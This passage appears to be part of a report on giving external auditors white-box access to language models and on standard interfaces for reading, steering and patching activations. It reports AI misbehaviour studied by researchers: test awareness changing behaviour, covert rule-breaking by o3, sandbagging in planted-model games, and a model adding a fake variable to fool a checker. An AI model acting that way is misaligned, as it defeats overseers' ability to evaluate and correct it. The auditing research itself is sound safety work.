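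The best argument for giving auditors activations is that companies already use them to support claims about safety. Anthropic's 6.5% figure depends on which transcripts it removed, which token it read and how its grader handled ambiguous descriptions. An auditor who can't read activations has to trust Anthropic on all of these. This argument holds even if activations reveal few problems that good queries would miss.

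### Which layers and tokens to expose

Different tasks have used very different parts of the model:

| Task | Model | Layers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies (Goyal and colleagues) | Four language models | Mostly the one 97% of the way through | Average over the reply |
| Recognising tests (Nguyen and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | Best results at layers 23 and 24 of 80 | Average over all tokens |
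| Hidden behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 40 and 50 of 80 | Each token in 50 prompts |
| Hidden objective (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Just before the middle | Mainly the one that opens the model's turn |
| Recognising tests (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About two-thirds of the way through | 50 random tokens from the replies |

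An interface that exposed only one fixed layer would be a poor choice, even though one layer may be enough for a particular test. An autoencoder trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the hidden-objective model revealed some of the model's individual biases but not the connection to reward models. The lie results don't show that the last layer is best either, because Goyal and colleagues added layers from the output inwards. They therefore measured what a middle layer adds to the later ones, not how well it works alone.

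On this evidence, auditors should be able to read activations at any layer and token, including the formatting tokens that mark the start of a turn. The interface should also be able to average activations over a reply before sending them. Saving every layer of Llama 3.3 70B for 3,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each would take about 3.9 terabytes, but saving an average for each reply would take about 3.9 gigabytes. Auditors would still need activations for individual tokens to use verbalisers and to detect any signal that an average would dilute.

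The same interface should offer log-probabilities, prefilling, text continuation without a chat format, and control over whose turn the model writes. These query functions supported the most successful tools in AuditBench, and an ordinary chat window doesn't provide them.

### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would give equally capable auditors the same time and computing power and vary only their access. One group would have the full set of query functions, a second would also have activations, a third would have the query functions and training data, and a fourth would have all three. This design could separate the effects of activations and training data, which the 2025 game could not do. Every group would need equally well-developed tools, including help with writing prompts.

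Some of the models should have no faults, so that auditors lose points for false alarms. The others should include both planted faults and faults that arose during normal training. The auditors shouldn't know what kinds of fault to expect. If they train probes, the final test should use kinds of lie that were missing from the probes' training. It should also compare the probes with a strong language model that reads the full transcript and can ask follow-up questions.

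Detecting a rise in success from 35% to 45% with 80% probability would take about 370 independent audits per group. This is unrealistic for human teams but feasible for AI agents. AuditBench ran 896 audits with each set of tools, but they covered only 14 behaviours, and repeated audits of the same behaviour are not independent. It is therefore more important for the next benchmark to include many more kinds of fault than to run extra audits of each one.

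## What patching, gradients and fine-tuning add

Reading activations can show that a model recognises a test, but not that the model behaves better because of it. To establish that, an auditor has to change something and observe the effect on the model's behaviour. Changes range from deleting a sentence of the model's reasoning to retraining its weights.

### Editing the chain of thought

A model generates each token from the text before it, so an auditor can stop it partway through its chain of thought, delete or insert a sentence about being tested, and let it continue from the edited text. Comparing many edited and unedited runs shows how much that sentence affects what the model does next.

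Apollo Research ran this experiment with OpenAI on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing o3's reasoning about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the first comparison, the written suspicion of a test prevented nearly half of the covert actions o3 would otherwise have taken. An auditor who could only read the reasoning would have seen the suspicion but not learned how much it changed o3's behavior.

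The edits remove only what the model wrote, so if o3 still represented internally that it was in a test, even 24.2% may understate how often it would act covertly in real use. An edit can also disrupt the reasoning in unrelated ways, so a careful auditor would delete other sentences of similar length as a control.

This test requires neither activations nor weights. Apollo Research points out that ordinary query access doesn't allow it. A company could still offer it as a form of prefilling in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reasoning instead of the start of its reply. That would be a small addition for a company that already shows auditors the raw reasoning.

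### Steering against test awareness

A model may recognize that it is being tested without writing that down, and an auditor then has to change its activations to suppress that awareness. Anthropic recorded Claude Opus 4.6's activations on pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a vector. During safety tests, the researchers steered the model away from that vector at every layer.

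They kept the change to about a tenth of the size of a typical middle-layer activation, roughly the most they could apply before the model began producing garbled or odd text. Because any disturbance might affect behaviour, they also steered with vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one pair about a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

Anthropic later repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using different vectors.

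| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors that moderately raised misbehaviour | One of four | All three |
| Misbehaviour when steered, compared with other models unsteered | Above Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 | Below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Largest increases | Helping users with misuse, obeying harmful system prompts | Helping users with misuse |
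| Little or no change | Blackmail, sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy | Power-seeking, self-preservation, deception |

The increases have at least two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may behave worse when it treats a situation as real, in which case ordinary tests make it look safer than it is. Or, as Anthropic suggests, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, so steering removes a defence it would also have in real use. An auditor could try to distinguish these explanations by steering the model on harmful requests that it doesn't identify as tests. If steering also made it comply more with those requests, the second explanation would be more likely.

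The results that showed no change are also hard to interpret. In the blackmail test, steering nearly eliminated Opus 4.6's written remarks about being tested, but an activation oracle still found unspoken awareness of the test in a fairly high share of transcripts. The model may have refrained from blackmail partly because it still recognised the test. On biology questions, suppressing test awareness or refusal made no significant difference to the model's scores, so Anthropic found no evidence that the model was hiding its knowledge.

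METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. Anthropic also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5, and again it does not always appear in the model's written output.

A prompt can sometimes do the same job as steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Saying in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, and steering vectors worked less well. But a more capable model might not treat such a statement as true.

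Models might also notice the steering. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect vectors added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of them and raised no false alarms on unsteered inputs. Detection didn't help the models resist, and the trained models were easier to steer than the originals. The result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could detect steering without such training, but auditors shouldn't assume that steering will go unnoticed.

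### Steering in a bias audit

Gender can influence a model's decision through a name, a job or a turn of phrase, so an auditor who only swaps "male" for "female" in a loan application may miss most of the effect. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead tried to change the model's internal representation of gender or race. They tested open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters on simulated court cases, credit decisions, university admissions and medical questions.

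For the credit decisions, they removed the applicant's gender from the text and moved the activations to a neutral point between masculine and feminine. They then steered the model in 11 steps from the masculine end to the feminine end and recorded its probability of calling the applicant a bad credit risk. The bias score is the slope of that probability across the steps. They also ran two tests that used only queries, one swapping the stated gender and the other inserting first names. In the table, a negative score means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men.

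| Model | Swapping the stated gender | Names used almost entirely by one sex | Steering, with vectors from two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 and −4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 and −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 and −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 and −2.2 |

The query scores are differences in percentage points between two groups, while the steering scores are changes per unit of steering, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. Steering revealed a bias in Llama 3.1 that swapping the stated gender almost entirely missed. The names also revealed it, without access to internals. Steering was therefore a useful warning that the usual query test was too weak, but a better query test could have found the same problem.

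Steering isolated gender more cleanly than inserting names did. Cyberey and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the model's decisions came from other facts, such as the applicant's credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07, perhaps because a name carries information besides gender.

The size of a steering score can depend heavily on the vector. On the court cases, the legal model Saul-7B had a racial bias score for convictions of 19.7 with one vector and 4.6 with another from a different layer. Both scores indicated more convictions for Black defendants. The two query tests gave scores with opposite signs, 2.9 when dialect indicated race and −14.7 when the prompt stated it. An auditor could use steering to look for bias, but a regulator would struggle to set a legal limit on a score that can vary fourfold with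 the choice of vector.

### Why patching supports a causal claim

A probe shows that a model's activations contain some information. Patching tests whether the model uses it.

Suppose the toy network had a third hidden value, h3 = 5x, that didn't affect its output. A probe that checked whether h3 was above 10 would separate input 3 from input 1, because h3 would be 15 for input 3 and 5 for input 1. But changing h3 from 15 to 5 in the run on input 3 would leave the output at 2. Replacing h2 in that run with its value from the run on input 1 raises the output to 6. Both hidden values distinguish the inputs, but only h2 affects the output.

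The Mythos Preview system card describes a training task in which the model was told not to use macros. The model used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The verbaliser's descriptions of its activations mentioned a trick to mislead an automated checker, although the model wrote nothing about a grader. Anthropic says it did not test whether this apparent awareness of a grader affected the model's output. An auditor who could patch activations could test this by replacing the relevant ones with values from a matching task that had no grader, then checking whether the model still added the variable.

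Steering also supports causal claims, but the auditor has to choose the size of the change. In patching, the replacement is a value the model has computed, but combining it with the run's other values can still create an unnatural state. Patching the toy network gives it hidden values of (6, 0), which no input can produce, and an output of 6, although its output never exceeds 2 in normal use. The patch correctly shows that h2 was lowering the output, but it doesn't predict how the network would behave for a user. Auditors can reduce this problem by taking replacements from a run that differs from the original in only one respect.

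### When auditors need gradients

Gradients are most useful when an auditor doesn't know what to change. For example, an auditor may want to find a prompt that produces a harmful reply. Software can use gradients to estimate which changes to a prompt would make that reply more likely, then test the most promising ones, keep the best and repeat.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested such searches on versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone cause harm. They tried five prompt attacks, two of which used gradients. Across the best version from each of eight unlearning methods, the most effective prompt attack raised the average biology test score only from 28% to 32%. Gradient-guided prompts therefore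 added at most about four points, although the researchers made the task harder by requiring each attack to work on any question.

They also used gradients to find disturbances to the activations that would restore the knowledge. Models vulnerable to these disturbances tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks too. The test took less computation than the leading prompt attacks, and an auditor could use one like it as a warning that a model may have weaknesses nobody has yet found a prompt to exploit.

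Auditors can also use gradients to trace an output back to its causes. Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 and then repeatedly wrote 48. Anthropic built an attribution graph, a map of the internal features that contribute to an output. Building one typically relies on backward passes through the model. Anthropic used the graph to trace the wrong answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model processed the problem. This supported the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

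An auditor could have reached that explanation without gradients. An activation oracle, applied to a token in the problem, described 48 as the standard answer. The training records were more direct evidence, because they showed that the model had been rewarded for answering 48 due to an incorrect label.

The steering audits didn't need gradients either. Anthropic made its vectors by subtracting activations. Cyberey and colleagues define their bias score as a gradient in the direction of the steering vector, but estimate it by running the model at 11 steering strengths. In the toy network, the gradient (1, −2) implies that adding (0, −1) will raise the output by 2, and steering gives the same result. Once an auditor has chosen a direction, a gradient mostly saves computing power.

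### Fine-tuning and knowledge that prompts miss

Fine-tuning was much more effective than prompting at recovering the biology knowledge that Che and colleagues had tried to remove. The scores below are averages over the same eight models. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Biology score |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% |
| After unlearning | 28% |
| After unlearning, with the best prompt attack | 32% |
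| After unlearning, with the best attack on activations or weights | 61% |

Fine-tuning showed that most of the methods had hidden the dangerous knowledge rather than removed it. An auditor who had only tried prompts would have concluded that it was largely gone. For six of the eight methods, the score rose by more than 25 points after a single training step on 64 examples, which is probably too little training to teach a model that much biology from scratch. The one model whose score stayed low, at 36% or less, had also lost much of its ability to write fluently.

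Fine-tuning can also give a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve. Che and colleagues tested 65 models, including versions from different stages of unlearning. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also tried unpublished prompt attacks of its own, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65 models. All 65 were derived from the same small model, so the result may not hold for a frontier model.

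Fine-tuning is easier to offer through an interface than gradients are, because the company can train the model on its own servers without showing the auditor any gradients or weights. Standard tests already exist in *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit of fine-tuning and other tampering attacks, defences and scoring methods.

Anthropic has used fine-tuning to test whether Opus 4.6 hides information in its chain of thought, for instance in its choice of words or punctuation. The researchers trained one copy of the base model on 11,000 of Opus 4.6's maths transcripts and another on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased. If the original wording had carried a hidden code, paraphrasing should have erased it and made the second copy worse at maths. The two performed about equally well, which suggests that most of the useful information was in readable language. An outside auditor would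 need the base model, the training transcripts and a lot of computing power to repeat this test. It took so much computing power that Anthropic ran it on a version of Opus 4.6 from before the end of training.

### The sandbagging games

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, could appear too weak to be dangerous and reach the public with too few safeguards. Taylor and colleagues describe games that the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025 to find out whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

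One team prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, performing below their full ability. A password restored that ability, so the organisers could confirm that it was there. A second team audited the models without knowing how the first team had trained them, and estimated the probability that each was sandbagging.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct solutions. They mostly used one solution from each test, hoping this would reveal hidden ability without teaching a harmless model much.

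| Model | Truth | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on cybersecurity | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In each phase, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models in the first phase and two of them in the second. Their estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging may be exaggerated, because they could win only by giving every sandbagging model at least 90% and every harmless one no more than 50%.

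After the first phase, the auditors called Cedar the only model fit for release. They reversed that verdict when training it on a single solution sharply raised its scores on several tests. They ran out of time to train Oak on a cybersecurity solution, and training it on solutions from other tests had no effect on its cybersecurity score. After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on a single cybersecurity solution raised that score by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it.

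More time would not have prevented every false alarm. Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training on one solution. So did another harmless model, which the auditors used for comparison, on a set of reasoning problems. The auditors had no clear way to tell a model that had been hiding its ability from one that had benefited from an example.

This matters less if the audit is about what a model can do. Training on one correct solution from a test was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models on that test. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tests themselves, because removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its testers would still need other evidence.

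The games also show that auditors need a fine-tuning service that allows training on dangerous subjects. Training Cedar on a science solution raised its cybersecurity score by 17 points, but Oak had to be trained on cybersecurity itself. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help with either one. Blocking dangerous subjects would make the service least useful in the tests where sandbagging matters most.

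Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than planted sandbagging. A model with its own reasons to sandbag might perform well whenever it recognised that it was being trained and continue to underperform elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, auditors may also lack correct solutions to train on.

### When the altered model is not the deployed one

A company could object that these tests examine a model it will never release. That is a good reason not to use them to predict how often a behavior will occur. The rate at which a steered Opus 4.6 helps with misuse is not the rate customers will see, and the 61% biology score doesn't mean that someone typing prompts could get the same answers.

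The objection is much weaker if other people can alter the model too. Customers can retrain some closed models through a fine-tuning service, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public or stolen. In those cases, the company has made the altered model possible, so a test that leaves it out is incomplete.

Auditors can learn about a model by altering it, even if nobody else can change it. For example, they can test whether unlearning removed dangerous knowledge or only hid it. Che and colleagues compare their approach to safety engineering, which requires buildings to withstand several times their expected load. The comparison is reasonable as long as the alteration doesn't introduce the fault. Auditors can check for this by making the same change to a model they trust, or by steering with an unrelated vector, as Anthropic did. They should also measure the altered model's general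 ability, as *TamperBench* does, because a badly damaged model is poor evidence about the original.

The best check is to find an ordinary input that produces the same problem. Cyberey and colleagues did this when they used first names to confirm the credit bias. Until an auditor finds such an input, a fault that appears only under steering or patching is a reason to investigate further but shouldn't count as proof that the released model will misbehave.

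### Which operations auditors need most

Fine-tuning has the strongest evidence, because it exposed knowledge and abilities that prompting had not. Editing the chain of thought comes next. It had a large effect on a frontier model and would take few resources to offer, but the evidence comes from only that model. The evidence on steering is harder to interpret and comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, including Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

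| Rank | Operation | Nearest substitute | Evidence still needed on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning | Prompts that try to bring out hidden abilities | Tests by outside auditors, including on sandbagging that nobody planted |
| 2 | Editing the chain of thought | Telling the model that it is not in a test | Repeats on other companies' models |
| 3 | Steering | More realistic tests, or a wider range of prompts | Tests by outside auditors that separate awareness of a test from recognition of misuse |
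| 4 | Patching | Steering | A comparison of what auditors find with each |
| 5 | Gradients | Many small changes to the input or activations | A comparison with other searches that use the same computing power |

The order of the last two is the least certain. The logical case for patching is strong, but the audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview relied on steering, so they don't show how much patching would add. Steering and patching both require permission to write to activations, so a company that built an interface for one could support the other with little extra work. Gradients rank last because auditors could often manage without them, and because Che and colleagues' gradient-guided prompts recovered very little on a small model. They could rank higher for audits of a frontier model with a rare hidden trigger, where there are too many possible changes to try and the auditor doesn't know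 where to start.

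## Whether one interface can fit differently built models

To read, steer or patch an activation, an auditor has to tell the company's software where it is in the model. Researchers who study openly published models have built several systems for specifying these locations, but the systems use different names even for the output of a layer. They still have enough in common for one interface to reach a few important points in nearly every current language model, but inside the layers, model designs differ too much for the same names to work everywhere.

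### How researchers address a point in a model

Most of these systems build on hooks in PyTorch, a popular library for writing neural networks. A PyTorch model consists of nested modules, such as a layer and the attention step inside it. A hook is a function that runs whenever a chosen module does and can save or change that module's inputs or outputs. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that hooks can't reach values in the middle of a module. PyTorch hooks also don't work on models written in other libraries, such as Google's Gemini models, which use JAX.

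TransformerLens, a library for studying how models compute their outputs, gives each point in a model's computation a fixed name. In TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, for example, `blocks.0.hook_in` always means the numbers entering the first layer, with their dimensions in the same order. The library can load more than 9,000 open models from over 50 architecture families.

NNsight keeps each model's own names for its internal parts. A researcher writes a short program that uses internal values as if they already existed, and NNsight runs it alongside the model. With one extra setting, the researcher can send the program to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared US service that keeps large open models loaded. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how NNsight turned the program into an "intervention graph", a list of operations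 and the points where they connect to the model. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked to save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to support the system for closed models, and encourage them to do so.

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is a library that describes each intervention in a configuration, so researchers can store the intervention and share the altered model. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds common names to NNsight and tests them whenever a model loads.

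Anthropic built an interface for its own closed models. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that names "probe points" in a model running on a server. A researcher sends a function to a point, which can read or replace the activations there. The tool could also calculate gradients and return weights. It took only about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems, and the company used it for nearly all its interpretability work. This is good evidence that a large developer can build such an interface, though Garcon's users were trusted colleagues and the available points varied between models.

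Newer tools work inside inference servers, the programs that answer many users' requests at once. *vLLM-Lens*, from the UK AI Security Institute, extends an open-source server called vLLM. When its developers tested it on a model with 30 billion parameters, it extracted activations about 8 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch-based software and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. They had tuned the tool for the computers used in the test, so the advantage may be smaller on others. Similar extensions include DMI-Lib, by Yu and colleagues, and IBM's vLLM Hook. vLLM also has its own extraction feature, described in its documentation under *Hidden State Extraction*.

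### Six names for the same numbers

Suppose an auditor wants the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes between layers for each token, as it leaves the fortieth layer. The tools name this point as follows:

| Tool | Name | Value of i |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, older name | `blocks.i.hook_resid_post` | 39 |
| TransformerLens, current name | `blocks.i.hook_out` | 39 |
| NNsight on a Llama model | `model.model.layers[i].output` | 39 |
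| NNsight on a GPT-2 model | `model.transformer.h[i].output` | 39 |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[i]` | 39 |
| vLLM's extraction feature | layer id `i` | 40 |

Most of the tools count layers from zero, so the fortieth layer is number 39. In vLLM's feature, the id for the last layer's output equals the number of layers, so the fortieth layer's output has id 40. An auditor who requested 39 from vLLM would get the output of the thirty-ninth layer instead. It would have the right size and cause no error, so the mistake could easily end up in a published audit.

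Translating between these names is simple. A company could keep its own names internally and add a short table that maps them to standard ones. It is harder to make sure that each name refers to the right numbers.

### When the right name gives the wrong numbers

In 2025, an update to Hugging Face's Transformers library changed what Llama and Qwen layers return. Each layer had returned a package whose first item was the activations for every prompt. After the update, it returned the activations alone, so code that still took the first item got only the first prompt's. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many experiments, and that nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day.

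vLLM creates a different trap. To save time, its Llama-style layers leave the last addition to the next layer and return two lists that still need adding together. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, warns that a simple hook would take the first list, which is the output of the feed-forward step, and mistake it for the residual stream. The resulting error would be about as large as the correct values. Undercurrent, Khatri's tool for running probes inside vLLM, adds the lists and stops with an error if a layer returns an unfamiliar format. In a test, its readings matched those from ordinary PyTorch software to within one part in a thousand. The test used two tiny models with random weights, so it shows that the method is sound but not that it works on a frontier model.

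The same name can also refer to differently scaled numbers. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading to make the model easier to analyse, while version 3 leaves them unchanged by default. For example, someone could rewrite the toy network from earlier with h1 = x instead of 2x, and an output of 2·h1 − 2·h2 to compensate. The outputs would stay the same for every input, but h1 would be half as large, so a probe with a threshold on h1 would give different answers.

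A common interface can't make one company's probe work on another company's model. The two models may have different widths, and even at the same width, the same concept will generally have a different direction in each. Auditors can still reuse the labelled texts, the choice of layer and tokens, and the method for training the probe.

A standard therefore needs tests as well as names. When a model loads, nnterp checks that:

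- activations have the expected dimensions;
- attention weights add up to one, if the researcher has asked for them;
- changing an activation changes the output;
- skipping a layer has the expected effect on later calculations.

Auditors could run a stronger test on a closed model without seeing its code. They would choose two prompts with the same number of tokens, copy the state after layer 40 from the second run into the first for every token, and let the first run continue. In an ordinary transformer, the next-token logits after this copy depend only on the copied state, so they should match the second run's logits apart from rounding. In the toy network, copying both hidden values for input 0.25, (0.5, 0), into the run on input 3 gives 0.5, the correct output for 0.25. If the interface exposed the feed-forward output by mistake, the logits would not match. The test would catch honest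 errors, but a company could still fake the result.

### Where designs differ

**Mixture-of-experts layers.** Many large models replace a layer's feed-forward step with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The step's hidden values are then no longer a single list of numbers. Patching is also harder, because the router may pick an expert in one run but not in the other. Auditors would need the router's scores to understand this, and Dumas lists access to them as future work.

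In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key sets the attention weight, which determines how much of the earlier token's value gets mixed in. GPT-2 computes all three in one multiplication, while many other models use three. TransformerLens hides this difference by splitting GPT-2's combined result. Many newer models also share each key among several queries, so a test that expects equal numbers of keys and queries will fail on them.

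**Recurrent layers.** Some models replace part of their attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text and have no attention weights. An auditor who patches one token's activations may also have to patch the summary, which carries information from that token to later ones. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* advises programmers to look up which layers contain a given part instead of assuming that the first layer is typical of the rest.

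**Fused operations.** Fast attention software combines several steps into one and never stores the attention weights. Auditors can switch to a slower method that does store them, as nnterp does, or save the queries and keys and recalculate the weights afterwards. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses recalculation to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Recalculation is better for an audit that needs only a few sets of weights, because the model can keep running as it does for customers.

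A large model may be split over eight or more processors, each holding a slice of every layer's weights. Partway through a layer, each processor has only part of the result. The processors combine their results at fixed points, after which each has the complete residual stream. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company used one of these points to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. The same approach lets vLLM-Lens read from a single processor, although it has to apply steering on all of them. For values that stay split, DMI-Lib labels each piece with the processor it came from so that users can reassemble them.

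An inference server combines tokens from many users into one batch and changes the mix at every step. For example, an auditor's four-token prompt might fill rows 1 to 4 of a table of activations, while two customers' latest tokens fill rows 5 and 6. At the next step, the auditor's request has only one new token, so the customers' tokens may move to rows 2 and 3. Software that kept reading rows 1 to 4 would then send customers' activations to the auditor. Undercurrent recalculates at each step which rows belong to which user. A company could also avoid the problem by running audits on a separate copy of the model, but it would need extra processors.

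**Reduced precision.** Companies save memory by storing numbers with fewer digits. Near 300, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can store only even whole numbers, so adding a steering value of 0.5 to an activation of 300 changes nothing. Reading activations can also affect the output. Yu and colleagues found that most of their reading points left a small model's output exactly the same, but reading queries or keys in bfloat16 changed it slightly because the software could no longer combine certain steps. With 32-bit numbers, the output stayed the same. An audit should state the precision it used and compare the model's output with and without the readings.

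### The points nearly all models share

| Point | Where it exists | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and logits | Practically all language models | Vocabularies differ |
| Residual stream between layers | Nearly all | Width and number of layers differ |
| Output of the attention step | Nearly all | A recurrent layer may take its place |
| Output of the feed-forward step | Nearly all | It may combine several experts |
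| Queries, keys and values | Models with attention | Number and layout differ |
| Attention weights | Models with attention | Fast software doesn't store them |
| Values inside the feed-forward step | Nearly all | They may belong to separate experts or processors |
| Router scores | Mixture-of-experts models | Tools have no settled name for them |
| Running summary | Models with recurrent layers | Its form depends on the design |

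The first four rows are the best candidates for a common standard. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that works on models split over several processors and exposes three of these points: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream after each layer.

The evidence that one interface can fit differently built models is strongest for the residual stream. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detecting probes on 371 conversations with each of five models, and each evaluation took between two and six minutes. The models came from five companies and had between 27 billion and a trillion parameters, and four of them use mixture-of-experts layers. The tool works only with the residual stream, and offers almost exactly the two operations that the comment on the Tinker post proposed, saving the stream and adding a vector to it.

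All five models have public weights and ran on the same server software. A company with a closed model would have to connect the interface to its own software. Elhage and colleagues say Garcon's code was closely tied to Anthropic's systems, so other companies couldn't simply have copied it. A standard would work better if it specified requests and results and left each company to write the code in between.

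### How much data leaves the server

At two bytes per number, the residual stream from all the layers of Llama 3 70B takes up:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

For 10,000 tokens, that is about 13 GB. The table shows how much an interface saves by returning less data. It assumes a connection of 60 MB per second, about the speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests.

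| What the auditor receives | Per token | For 10,000 tokens | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 13 GB | 3.6 minutes |
| One layer | 16 KB | 164 MB | 2.7 seconds |
| One probe score per token | 4 bytes | 40 KB | Less than a millisecond |

An audit with 1,000 conversations of this length would produce 13 TB from all the layers but only 40 MB of probe scores.

Other internal values can take up much more space. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, by the team behind DMI-Lib, finds that the tool's full capture collects about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's feature on a small model. Attention weights take up even more space, because every token has a weight for every earlier one. Llama 3 70B has 64 sets of attention weights per layer, so storing all of them as full tables for one 10,000-token text would take about a terabyte.

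Even one layer's activations can be too large for an ordinary API reply. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* gives an example in which activations from four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, on a text of about 8,000 tokens, take up 268 MB. vLLM's extraction feature therefore writes the activations to a file and returns its location. Some methods need far more text than others. Goodfire collected one layer's activations for three billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder, and the compressed files took up about 33 TB. An outside auditor who wanted to train one on a closed model would have to do it on the company's servers.

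Garcon solves this problem by letting researchers process activations where the model runs. For example, the server can go through millions of texts and keep only the ten that most strongly activate each part of the model. Elhage and colleagues estimate that sending every activation to the researcher would be orders of magnitude slower.

Collecting activations also slows the model down. Capturing one layer for every token made vLLM about 20% slower in the vLLM-Lens test. DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time in ordinary batch tests. But when Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 reading points, including attention weights, in a test that only processed prompts, the run took about seven to eight times as long.

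Some tools discard data to keep the model fast. In one of Khatri's tests, a deliberately slow probe processed only about half of the 1,008 activations when the software could discard the rest. When the software had to keep them all, the model generated text at less than half its normal speed. Discarding data is reasonable for monitoring live traffic, but an auditor looking for a rare event needs every activation, or at least a count of the missing ones.

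### Three designs for a standard

A standard could let auditors request fixed points by name, send programs to the model, or call ready-made functions. The three requests below are examples for a fictional model, and no existing tool uses their format.

**Fixed named points.** The auditor chooses from a published list of points and operations.

```
ILLUSTRATION 1: read a named point
model version:  Example-70B, release 3, weights fingerprint 7f3a91
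location:       residual stream after layer 40, counting from 1
tokens:         every token in the reply
operation:      read
precision:      16-bit, the same as for customers
log entry:      audit 12, request 1, time, fingerprint of the result
```

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, so it changes if the company changes the model. Someone else can use the fingerprint and the log entry to repeat the request and check whether they get the same result.

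This design is the easiest to define and test. A company can see what each request will reveal, and an auditor can send the same request to several companies. Steering requests need a few more fields. In vLLM-Lens, they contain the vector, layers, tokens and strength, and a setting that adjusts the vector to the size of the activations. A standard would have to define that setting too, or auditors couldn't compare results between companies.

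However, auditors can do only what the list allows, and they may have to move a lot of data to do it. To patch an activation, they would download it from one run and upload it to another. In an experiment with thousands of patches, they would spend most of their time waiting for these transfers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF much faster at patching than Petals, a system that sends activations back to the user for each change.

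**A program sent to the model.** The auditor describes a whole experiment, and the server runs it.

```
ILLUSTRATION 2: run a patching experiment
model version:  Example-70B, release 3, weights fingerprint 7f3a91
location:       residual stream after layer 40, counting from 1
tokens:         last token of the prompt
operation:      run prompt A and save the state at this location
                run prompt B and record the log-probability of "yes"
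                run prompt B with the saved state and record it again
                return the two log-probabilities
precision:      16-bit, the same as for customers
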